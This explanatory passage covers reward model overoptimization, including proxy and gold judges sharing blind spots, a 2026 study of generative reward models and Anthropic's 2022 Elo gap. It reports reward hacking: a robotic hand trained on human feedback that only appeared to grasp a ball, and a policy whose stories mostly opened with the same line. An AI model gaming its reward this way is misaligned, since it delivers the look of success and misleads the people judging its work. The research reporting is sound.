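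Proxies and judges are often built from similar language models, so they may share blind spots that people don't have. Gao and colleagues add that people's labels can differ from what people want. In one earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows that a high gold score can be misleading. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes for Reddit stories, agreed with 79% of held-out votes. Its labels on pairs of stories were used to train proxy reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which then trained policies to write stories. Larger proxies generally produced better policies by the judge's ratings, even when the proxy was larger than the policy.

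Accuracy, however, was a poor guide to which proxy to use. Proxies that gave only a verdict were less accurate at every size than those that reasoned first, but they trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. For one reasoning proxy, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Raychev and colleagues changed the training method along with the format, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. In one of the seven settings, 94% of the winning policy's stories opened with the same line. A second, larger AI judge preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm the advantage.

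In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, crowdworkers chatted with versions of a policy from successive stages of reinforcement learning and chose between their replies. The Elo ratings from those choices were well below those the reward model had predicted. Much of the gap arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts used to make the prediction, and the researchers also attributed part of it to failures of the reward model.
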